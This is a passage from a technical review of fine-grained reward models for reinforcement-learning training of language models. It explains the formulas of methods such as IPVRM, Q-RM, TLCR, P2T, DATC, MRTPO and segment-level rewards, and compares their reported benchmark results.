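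TCRM matches the model trained on PRM800K on grade-school problems but scores 16 points lower on Omni-MATH. ProcessBench's annotators found that about half of the correct final answers on Omni-MATH came from solutions with a faulty step. Training on outcomes treats these faulty steps as successes, which is consistent with TCRM's lower score on the harder problems.

### IPVRM: training log-ratios on every prefix

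Gao and colleagues apply prefix training to log-ratios. The implicit PRM fits the sum of an answer's log-ratios to its label, while their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) fits the average log-ratio of every prefix:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big]$$

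Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $z$ is the answer's label and $m$ is a positive margin. The loss pushes the score of every prefix above $m$ if the answer is correct and below $-m$ if it is wrong. A prefix that occurs in both correct and wrong answers is pushed in both directions. Dividing by $t$ keeps the score from growing with length.

Because of the margin, $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ is not a true probability. The training data also distort it, because Gao and colleagues kept only problems with both correct and wrong answers and used one of each per problem. A problem that the policy solves four times in five therefore looks like one it solves half the time.

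The credit for a token is the change in the prefix score before dividing by length:

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

This is the same formula as in DPO and the implicit PRM, so IPVRM changes only how it trains the ratios. The formula also leaves a small mismatch between training and use. For example, if ten tokens have a total score of 5 and the next token adds 0.3, that token's credit is positive, but the average score that the model trained on falls from 0.50 to 0.48. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the credit isn't a change in probability.

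Prefix training still improved error-finding on all four base models. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Base model | Implicit PRM | IPVRM | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The gain was much smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model than with the smallest Qwen. Q-RM, which has no prefix targets, came within a point of IPVRM on three of the four models. Prefix training clearly helps log-ratios, but these results don't show that it is the only good remedy.

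Gao and colleagues also varied how much each part of an answer counted in the loss. On Qwen3 0.6B, giving early prefixes more weight raised F1 to 40.1, while giving late ones more weight lowered it to 37.2. Favouring late prefixes worked better for choosing among complete answers to MATH problems, with an accuracy of 46.5% against 43.1% when early ones were favoured. A developer may therefore want different weights for locating mistakes and for ranking answers.

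### Credit for tokens the policy didn't write

A language model computes probabilities for every possible next token at once, so IPVRM can also score tokens that the policy considered but didn't write. Gao and colleagues use this in distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL). At each position, they take the candidate tokens above a minimum probability and give each one the credit

$$A(s_t,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s_t)},$$

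where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. They weight each candidate by its probability under that policy and apply PPO's clipping. Suppose the policy gives "15" a probability of 65% and "16" a probability of 30%, while IPVRM gives them 90% and 5%. With $\beta = 1$, the credits are +0.33 and −1.79. The policy becomes less likely to write "16" even if its sampled answer contained "15".

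Apart from the clipping and the minimum probability, this is on-policy distillation with IPVRM as the teacher. The written tokens also receive credit from the checked final answer and from later changes in IPVRM's score. Qwen3 8B averaged 33.5% on five maths benchmarks after GRPO with checked answers alone. Adding IPVRM raised this to 36.3%, and also scoring the unwritten candidates raised it to 37.7%. On the three smaller models, scoring the candidates added only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

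Gao and colleagues say that DistRL brings limited gains when the reward model is unreliable, but their results are mixed. On Qwen3 0.6B, DistRL added 0.1 points with DPO's log-ratios, 0.4 with IPVRM and 1.4 with the implicit PRM. IPVRM still gave the best final result.

They also tested whether a token's credit predicted success. They cut answers to MATH problems at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens and completed each branch once. Over 2,500 branches, the correlation between the token's credit and the result was 0.02, about what chance alone could produce. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that the individual credits are right, but a weak correlation was likely even if they were, because one token rarely decides a long answer and one completion is a noisy test.

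### When the policy changes

Prefix values change as the policy learns. If the shirt policy learns to check its subtraction and recovers from "20 − 5 = 16" 60% of the time instead of 10%, the value of that prefix rises from 0.1 to 0.6, even though the line is still wrong. A frozen prefix model would keep giving it a value near 0.1. In theory, Q-RM's target doesn't have this problem because it concerns the best possible policy, but as the policy changes it can still produce text unlike Q-RM's training data.

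Gao and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to keep training the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Without adjustment, IPVRM's accuracy soon fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen IPVRM. They attribute this to unbalanced labels, since easy problems yield mostly correct answers.

They fixed it by giving rare results more weight. If a share $\mu$ of the answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of $1-\mu$ and each wrong one a weight of $\mu$. With nine correct answers and one wrong one, both groups have a total weight of 0.9. They also added $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$ to the prefix score inside the loss, so IPVRM only has to learn how an answer differs from what is normal for that problem. On Qwen3 0.6B, these changes raised the policy's average accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

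Frequent updates to the reward model may matter less when its prefix values serve only as a baseline. Nikulkov's frozen TCRM worked about as well as a trained critic in that role, even though the policy's answers changed during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used token scores directly as credit and found that retraining the reward model helped most when the initial policy was poor at the task. Updating it only during the first half of policy training reduced computation by 25–30% with little loss in performance.

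## Token-level rewards from fine-grained labels and from dividing up a coarser score

Log-ratio and prefix models infer each token's worth from labels for whole answers. Developers can instead label smaller parts of an answer, or divide an existing score for an answer or step among its tokens.

### Labels for sentences and spans

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had a small language model answer questions from passages of text and asked annotators to mark the errors. They distinguished irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that were false or that the passages didn't support, and missing information. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause or sentence contained one. The team therefore trained three reward models, which score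 relevance for each clause, facts for each sentence and completeness for the whole answer. Each score goes to the last token of its segment:

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k$ is the score from model $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where its segment $j$ ends. The relevance and fact models return +1 for an error-free segment and −1 for one with an error.

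Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers in pairs, and annotators agreed more often on the marks than on the comparisons. Human judges rated the policy trained on these scores above one trained on preferences in 30.5% of cases and below it in 24.5%. The lead is modest and the baseline was weak, since the preference model picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time.

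The three scores also have to balance one another. Without the relevance model, answers became about three-quarters longer because the policy copied text from the passages. The fact model gave +1 for every supported sentence, so each copied sentence raised the total.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity detector and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score. These rewards add up to the same total as a single score at the end, apart from a constant, but they reduced toxicity more. The most toxic of four samples had an average toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single score.

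### Labels from an AI editor

Single tokens are harder to label. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) argues that even people struggle, because a token often has no clear meaning on its own. One way to avoid labeling tokens by hand is to have an AI editor correct the answer with as few changes as possible. A program then compares the two versions and labels the changed tokens as bad.

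In *TLCR* (2024), GPT-4 receives a preferred and a rejected answer and minimally revises the rejected one. Tokens it deletes or replaces count as negative, tokens it adds count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A second model learns to predict the probability $D_t$ that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. During PPO, each token's reward is $r_t = 2D_t - 1$, which lies between −1 and +1.

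A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 4.68 for PPO with one score per answer. Rounding the rewards to −1, 0 or +1 gave 4.89. Ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's revisions scored 4.21, so the revised text alone doesn't explain the gain. The policy can also exploit the labels by changing the length of its answers, which grew longer when it was trained with only the positive rewards and shorter with only the negative ones.

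Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, apply the idea to reasoning in a method called RLMEC. Claude 2 rewrites wrong solutions with the correct solution in view, and a smaller model learns to do the same. That model's probability $P_t$ for each token of the policy's answer then becomes a reward:

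$$r_t = \mathrm{clip}(P_t - 0.5,\ a,\ b)$$

For wrong answers, the lower limit $a$ is −0.1 and the upper limit $b$ is 0, so an incorrect "16" with 2% probability gets −0.1 and a correct token with 95% probability gets 0. For right answers, the limits are 0 and 0.5. The policy also learns to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on the changed tokens.

RLMEC raised a 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 41.0% to 44.3%, compared with 40.9% for ordinary PPO. The token rewards seem to have contributed little. Removing the token-level supervision lowered accuracy by at most about 0.7 points on three benchmarks and slightly raised it on GSM8K. Removing the imitation component cut GSM8K accuracy from 58.2% to 7.4%.

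Edits also don't show exactly where an answer went wrong. To correct the shirt answer, an editor must change "16" to "15" and also "10% of 16 is 1.60, total 17.60" to "10% of 15 is 1.50, total 16.50". The later numbers followed correctly from the mistake, yet they get the same negative label. Conversely, if an answer omits the tax, the correction adds a line, and the total may be the only bad token in the original. If the whole approach is wrong, the editor must replace nearly everything, and the labels no longer show where the error is.

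### Dividing a score among the tokens

Redistribution needs no new labels. It takes a score $R$ for an answer or step and gives each token

$$r_t = w_t R, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1.$$

Suppose a reward model gives the wrong shirt answer a score of −1, and some method puts most of the weight on "16".

| Stretch of text | Weight | Its own share | Its share plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% of 20 is 5" | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
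| "20 − 5 =" | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| "16" | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| "10% of 16 is 1.60, total 17.60" | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

As with log-ratio rewards, the effect depends on how the trainer turns rewards into credit. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ uses the last column, minus the critic's prediction. The correct first line then receives the full −1, as it would with a single reward at the end, and dividing up the score mainly reduces the penalty on the text after the mistake. A trainer that uses each token's own share also reduces the penalty on the text before it.

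With positive weights, every token's reward has the same sign as the whole answer's score. If the policy had written "16", noticed the error and then reached $16.50, the score would be +1, and a large weight on "16" would reward the mistake more than any other token.

### Weights from attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score $R$ among the answer's tokens using the attention weights in the model's final layer, taken at the last token. It averages these weights over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the answer, which gives the token weights $\alpha_t$. Each token receives $\beta\alpha_t R$, and the last token also receives $(1-\beta)R$, so the total is still $R$. The reward model computes its attention anyway, so the weights require almost no extra computation.

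The table shows the average reward during PPO training. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | One reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Giving every token an equal share of the reward ignores which tokens mattered, but in dialogue it brought most of the improvement that attention did, so much of the benefit there came from spreading the reward out. In further tests, training became unstable as answers got longer with a single final reward, but not with spread-out rewards. On the film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single reward, so the attention weights themselves must have helped.

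Attention shows which tokens a model draws on, but not whether they raised or lowered its score. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy and instead proposes Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each part of a text according to its marginal contribution to the score.

### Weights from gradients

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* calls its method P2T. It divides a step's score $R_s$ according to each token's influence $I_i$, the change in that score when a padding token replaces the token. Running the model once per token would be slow, so P2T estimates all the influences from one gradient computation:

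$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s\cdot(e_i - e_\varnothing), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents the token inside the reward model, $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for the padding token, and the sum is over the tokens in the step. P2T adds $r_i$ to GRPO's usual advantage.

With $\eta = 0.5$ and a step score of −1, a token with a weight of 0.6 gets a reward of −1.3, and one with a weight of 0.1 gets −1.05. P2T keeps the full step score as a baseline because the estimated influences are noisy. This gives every token a stable signal and limits how far a wrong estimate can shift a token's reward to half the step score.

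On seven maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% after GRPO, 50.6% with undivided step scores added and 53.8% with P2T. Dividing the scores accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained. That is a lot for a small adjustment, since the average token's reward in a 50-token step changes by only 1%.

P2T ignores the sign of the influence, so in a bad step it also adds to the penalty of tokens that raised the score. A signed version, which rewards those tokens and penalises the ones that lowered it, reached 52.6%, which beat undivided step scores but not the unsigned version. The paper suggests this is because positive and negative terms don't balance within a step. The estimated signs may also often be wrong. The estimates are sensitive to the choice of blank: replacing tokens with the end-of-response marker instead of padding cut accuracy to 50.3%, no better than leaving the step scores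 undivided.

Comparing a token with a blank also differs from what training does, which is to shift probability between the token and its alternatives. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, build their method, DATC, around that shift. They compute

$$d_t = g_t\cdot k_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{A d_s/\tau}},$$

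where $g_t$ is the change in the policy's logits that would most increase the reward model's score, $k_t$ is the change that makes the written token more likely, $A$ is the answer's GRPO advantage, $T$ is its length and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Each token's credit is $w_t A$. The weights average 1 instead of summing to 1, which keeps the overall size of GRPO's update.

Suppose the policy gives "15" a probability of 70% and "16" a probability of 30%, and the reward model's gradient assigns them +1 and −1. Then $d_t$ is −0.59 if the policy wrote "16" and +0.25 if it wrote "15". In a failed answer with $A = -1$ and $\tau = 1$, "16" receives 2.3 times the penalty of a token whose $d_t$ is +0.25. Unlike P2T's weights, these weights distinguish a harmful token from a helpful one, although the helpful one is still penalized.

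Hu and colleagues trained chat models on a whole-answer preference score. A Qwen3-14B base model won 49.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when trained with DATC and 37.4% when trained with GRPO. With the instruction-tuned version, DATC led by only 0.9 points, less than the variation between DATC runs. Two Llama models gained 2.9 and 5.5 points.

P2T won 36.4% in the same test on the Qwen base model, about level with GRPO, though it was run without the step scores it was designed to use. RED, which rewards each token by the change it causes in the reward model's score, won only 13.2%. RED may have done poorly because ordinary preference models are close to chance on half-finished answers, as Nikulkov found. Wu and colleagues' toxicity rewards also used changes in a score, but a toxicity detector can score unfinished text.

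### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that people judge claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy preference score straight into tokens amplifies the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens:

$$r_{s,t} = R\cdot\frac{u_s}{\sum_k u_k}\cdot c_{s,t}, \qquad \sum_t c_{s,t} = 1$$

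To find the sentence values $u_s$, the method replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the reward changes. It then applies a bargaining rule based on maximising $\sum_s \log u_s$. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the rule avoids giving any sentence a value close to zero. A small network, trained alongside the policy without token labels, sets the token shares $c_{s,t}$.

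With a 9-billion-parameter policy, early training was less stable when the score was divided among tokens alone than among sentences alone, especially at high learning rates. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the full method beat attention weights 51.5% of the time and lost 38.0%. It lost 35.4% of comparisons with the sentence-only version and 41.6% with the token-only version. These results therefore support using sentences more for stability than for the quality of the final answers.

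*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* describes a reward model that scores each sentence by how much it changes the model's output. The answer's score is a weighted sum of these changes. If the weights were equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-answer model, so the model learns the weights from preferences. The sentence-level model beat a whole-answer model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers.

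### Replaying an answer with a verifier's information

Many tasks have several verifiers, each checking a different part of the answer. If the shirt answer gets an advantage of +1 for its format and −1 for its wrong total, and every token receives both, the advantages cancel and the policy learns nothing from the answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, separate the two with a method called MRTPO. For each reward $k$, the policy reads its own answer twice. One prompt includes the information behind every verifier, such as a reference answer, an error message or a formatting rule, while the other leaves out the information for reward $k$. The relevance $q_{k,t}$ of a token is the distance between the policy's next-token predictions in the two readings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The credit for a token is then

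$$A_t = \sum_k A_k w_{k,t}, \qquad w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

up to a common scale, where $A_k$ is the answer's advantage on reward $k$ and $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance. With $\beta = 0.5$, every token keeps at least half of its normal credit. If "16" has a weight of 3 for correctness and 0.5 for format, its credit is −2.5. If the word "total" has the reverse weights, its credit is +2.5.

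Zhai and colleagues tested the relevance scores on instructions whose verifiers check a known part of the response. That part made up about 10% of the tokens but accounted for around 30% of the distance when the response satisfied the instruction.

The table compares MRTPO with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately but gives every token the same credit.

| Task and model | GDPO | MRTPO |
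|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3B | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, 7B | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench), 4B | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench), 7B | 35.7% | 38.9% |

In tool use, MRTPO and GDPO produced nearly equal final results, but policies learned the required format far sooner with MRTPO. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy used that format in 97% of cases with MRTPO, compared with 2% with GDPO.

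### What dividing a score can add or change

A score of −1 doesn't show where the mistake is, so any information about location must come from the source of the weights that multiply it. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, describes calculating the true immediate rewards from a delayed reward alone as infeasible with current methods.

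Attention and gradients contain information about what a reward model responds to. Shuffling the weights within each answer tests whether this information is useful, because the weights stay the same but go to the wrong tokens. Shuffling reduced DATC's win rate from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, and MRTPO's accuracy on database queries from 73.2% to 71.0%, also below its baseline, so it matters in both methods which tokens get which weights. But if the reward model wrongly prefers "16", its gradients will direct credit towards the error. MRTPO is less exposed to this problem because it draws on reference answers and error messages, which GDPO uses only to compute the rewards.

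Dividing a score among tokens can also change what the policy learns. Chan and colleagues offer a proof that attention shares preserve the best policy, treating the running total of the shares as a potential like those of Ng and colleagues. However, the running total isn't a valid potential, because it depends on the finished answer and ends at $R$, which differs between answers. The goal of training is still unchanged, because the shares of each answer add up to $R$.

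PPO may still move away from that goal. It credits a token only with the rewards that come after it, which is normally harmless because a token can't affect earlier rewards. Here a token can affect them, because the finished answer determines how the score is divided among all the tokens. Suppose one ending gives the answer a score of 1.0 and receives 40% of that score, while another gives it 0.9 and receives 80%. PPO credits the endings with 0.40 and 0.72, so it favours the second even though the answer scores lower.

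P2T, DATC and MRTPO adjust each token's credit directly, so a guarantee about total rewards doesn't apply to them. Hu and colleagues prove that DATC's weights increase the predicted gain in reward, but only for very small updates and only if the policy could adjust its logits at each position independently. A real language model doesn't meet the second condition, because all positions share the same parameters.

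## Training results with outcome, step-level and token-level rewards compared

Many papers report that finer-grained rewards train better policies, but rewards of different granularity usually differ in other ways too. They may come from different labels, and the training algorithm may use them differently to assign credit. The most useful experiments change only one of these factors at a time.

### Q-RM against other reward models

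Chen and colleagues compared their token-level model, Q-RM, with five other reward models by using each to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on GSM8K and MATH. All six reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same pairs of one right and one wrong answer. To build the pairs, the researchers sampled 108 answers to each problem from nine language models and checked the results, which gave 45,364 pairs for GSM8K and 94,941 for MATH.

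The table shows how often the trained policy solved a problem in one attempt, averaged over the two test sets. The average was 45.33% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Reward model | Unit with a score | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Whole answer | 46.74% | 48.58% |
| Attention shares | Token | 46.72% | 45.81% |
| Implicit PRM | Token | 47.00% | 46.70% |
| Log-ratios from DPO | Token | 48.03% | 47.55% |
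| Averaged token scores | Token | 48.53% | 47.08% |
| Q-RM | Token | 52.59% | 53.28% |

Q-RM did best with both training algorithms. But under REINFORCE the outcome model beat the other four token-level models, so scoring every token can't by itself explain Q-RM's success. Q-RM also came first and the outcome model second under REINFORCE on two other tasks, answering questions about passages and following general instructions, although on instructions the outcome model was only 0.01 points ahead of the next model. Under PPO, the policy trained with averaged token scores won 28.9% of comparisons on instructions and the one trained with Q-RM won 27.2%, a difference of about one standard error.

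PPO's settings may have lowered the outcome model's results. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the usual 1. At 0.9, a reward on the last token counts for 35% of its value ten tokens earlier and 0.5% fifty tokens earlier, so the policy learns almost nothing from it about the early part of an answer. Q-RM avoids this because the trainer uses each token's score directly as credit, without adding up later rewards. Some of Q-RM's 5.85-point lead over the outcome model under PPO may therefore come from how the trainer uses the scores rather than from the scores themselves. Using another model's token scores directly as credit would help separate these two explanations.

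Better use of the outcome scores also narrows the gap. RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, reached 50.25% with outcome scores, and GRPO reached 49.32%. Both sampled four answers per prompt, while the PPO and REINFORCE runs sampled one. Q-RM leads RLOO by 2.3 points with PPO and 3.0 with REINFORCE. The maths results are reported without margins of error.

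Q-RM's advantage is larger when the policy gets several attempts at each problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy solved 55.5% of MATH problems at least once in 16 attempts. RLOO lowered this to 47.4% and GRPO to 51.1%, even though both improved accuracy on the first attempt. PPO with Q-RM raised it to 64.2%. PPO with averaged token scores reached 62.7%, so this benefit may extend to other token-level models.

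### Better rankings, worse policies

Chen and colleagues also tested how often three of the reward models ranked the right answer higher in 787 pairs from GSM8K. The outcome model and the log-ratios were more accurate than Q-RM, but policies trained with them performed worse. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the outcome model learns to score whole answers, not the individual actions that matter more in training. This fits the allocation problem, since many sets of token scores can produce the same ranking of whole answers. Accuracy at ranking whole answers is therefore a poor basis for choosing a token-level reward model for training.

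Chen and colleagues also used Q-RM to score the tokens a policy generated before and after training. Training made low-scoring tokens rarer without making high-scoring ones much more common. They suggest that penalties affect the policy more than rewards do because it mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. Q-RM provided both the training signal and the scores, so this test doesn't show whether the low-scoring tokens were real mistakes.

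### Q-RM against a step-level model

Chen and colleagues trained a step-level reward model on PRM800K's human labels and used it in PPO on MATH. The policy's accuracy peaked at 28.20%, barely above the 27.57% from supervised fine-tuning and below the 31.60% reached with Q-RM.

The two reward models in this comparison differ in training data as well as granularity. Q-RM was trained on nine models' answers to MATH's training problems, while PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4. The unfamiliar style of those solutions may also have hurt PRM800K's results in the Math-Shepherd experiments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Q-RM would perform against a step-level model trained on the policy's own answers.

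Chen and colleagues also report that, to reach similar accuracy, PPO needed nearly 12 times as many training samples with the outcome model as with Q-RM on GSM8K, and nearly 11 times as many with the step-level model as with Q-RM on MATH. These ratios don't account for computation. They also depend heavily on how well the baselines were tuned, because a method with higher final accuracy will usually pass a baseline quickly if the baseline levels off early.

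The main experiments used reward models about 23 times the size of the policy, a ratio few developers could afford with a larger policy. In a smaller test under REINFORCE, where the reward model and the policy each had 8 billion parameters, Q-RM still beat the outcome model and the log-ratios on GSM8K and MATH. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend a larger reward model, because judging tokens is harder than judging whole answers.

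### A process reward that gives every token the same credit

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K using GRPO. Its process reward is the share of steps whose calculation matches one in the reference solution, with a penalty for answers that are much too long. The paper compared this reward with one for a correct final answer and with three mixtures of the two.

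| Weight on process reward | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The process reward led by ten points, but finer credit wasn't the reason, because the trainer combined the step checks into one number per answer and GRPO gave every token in the answer the same advantage. In the wrong shirt answer, for example, only the first of the three lines matches the reference solution, so the whole answer gets a reward of about 0.33, and the correct first line receives the same credit as "20 − 5 = 16".

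Unlike the final-answer check, the process reward also uses the reference solution's intermediate results and gives partial marks. Partial marks matter because GRPO learns nothing when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward. With the five answers per prompt used here, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time will get five wrong answers 59% of the time. The process reward can still give those wrong answers different rewards.

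The effect on reasoning quality is also unclear. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% after outcome training and 60% with the 0.9 mixture. Although process training rewarded matching the reference calculations, the process-trained model did so in only 64% of its steps, compared with 77% for the outcome-trained model. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. They suggest that conflicting signals explain why the 0.1 mixture did worse than either reward alone, but variation between runs could also explain it.

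### Sentences and segments

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to compare rewards for four units of text. They argue that a token is often only part of a word, so its contribution depends on tokens that the reward model hasn't seen yet. They start a new segment wherever a language model is very uncertain about the next token, usually at the start of a phrase. The reward model scores each segment, and they average these scores to train it on preferences between whole answers.

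The table shows win rates for a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 policy. In the last two rows, the unit that the reward model learned to score differs from the unit that the trainer rewarded.

| Unit scored by the reward model | Unit rewarded in training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Whole answer | Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
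| Token | Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Segment | Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Segment | Whole answer | 27.2% | 30.9% |
| Whole answer | Segment | 14.4% | 11.1% |

Training with segment-level rewards gave the best results on both benchmarks. When Yin and colleagues combined the segment model's scores into one reward per answer, most of the advantage disappeared. The reward model was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that rewarding the policy at several points in an answer helps. Scoring segments with a whole-answer model left the policy worse than before training, probably because such models score unfinished answers inaccurately.

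On the other two base models, token-level rewards beat whole-answer rewards on both benchmarks. With Llama-3-8B, for example, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 18.7% with whole-answer rewards, 26.0% with token-level rewards and 30.4% with segment-level rewards. Segment-level rewards gave the best results on all three base models, while the order of the other two depended on the model and benchmark.

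Segments averaging about 10 to 22 tokens worked well, and shorter ones did worse. In one example, the token-level model gave high scores to parts of words, even when the answer repeated a sentence, while the segment model gave the repetitions consistently low scores.

However, the segment model's lead depended on how Yin and colleagues scaled its scores. The average and spread of segment scores change over the course of an answer, so they standardised each score according to its position. Three simpler approaches reduced the AlpacaEval result to between 17.3% and 20.3%, well below the result for whole-answer rewards. How the trainer spread a segment's reward over its tokens mattered too:

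- Dividing the reward equally among the segment's tokens gave the 31.1% and 34.0% in the table.
- Giving the full reward to every token, which makes long segments count for more, lowered the results to 26.3% and 23.0%.
- Putting the reward on a single token and leaving the others at zero gave 26.0% on AlpacaEval but 39.1% on Arena-Hard, with much longer answers.

These differences are as large as those between units, so a poor result for one unit may only mean that the trainer scaled its rewards badly.

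*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* describes a similar experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained on sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained on whole-answer rewards and 53.4% against one trained on token rewards. Adjusted for length, its win rates were 51.4% and 62.8%, a slight advantage over whole-answer rewards and a clear one over token rewards.

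This experiment also tested the reward model and the unit of credit separately. Combining the sentence scores into one reward per answer produced a policy that lost to the original in 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after adjusting for length. Using a whole-answer model to score sentences produced a much worse policy, which lost 76.5% of comparisons. Both results agree with Yin and colleagues' findings. A simpler sentence-level model, which averaged its scores without first taking differences between sentences, did worse than the whole-answer model, so even sentence-level models need a suitable training method.

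### Segments without a learned reward model

A fine-grained reward model may perform poorly because tokens are too small a unit or because its scores are inaccurate. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with estimates of prefix values obtained by sampling. The policy wrote nine completions from each boundary between segments, and a program checked the results. Each segment's credit was the change in success rate from its start to its end.

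Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with segments of different sizes, measured in "cutpoints", or tokens to which the policy gave a low probability. Segments with two cutpoints worked slightly better than segments with five, while segments with 100 did much worse. Smaller segments therefore did no harm when the estimates came from the policy's own completions, but going below five cutpoints gained little.

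These estimates are still noisy. With nine completions, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. But the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so their errors tend to cancel over many answers. By contrast, a learned model that always scores line breaks too high adds the same error to every answer, and more training reinforces it.

Guo and colleagues also found a simpler way to improve credit assignment, which was to update the policy only on low-probability tokens, which they reasoned cause most changes in value. This raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, although GRPO still used one reward per answer. The segment method reached 56.7% with the same restriction and 55.0% without it. Choosing which tokens to update therefore gives GRPO about 8 of the 11 points by which the segment method beats ordinary GRPO.

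For longer reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a version of the method that reuses the sampled completions. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens per answer, it solved 73.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it solved 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for GRPO. The finer credit seems mainly to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens.

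### Step and token rewards for agents

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested step and token rewards on agents. Each step is a full turn, containing the agent's reasoning and action. The paper's method, iStar, ranks the agent's attempts at a task by outcome and trains a DPO model on pairs of better and worse attempts. The reward for a turn is the log-ratio of its probability under this model to its probability under the previous version of the policy. iStar standardises these rewards over all the turns in a group of attempts, then adds them to the usual outcome advantage.

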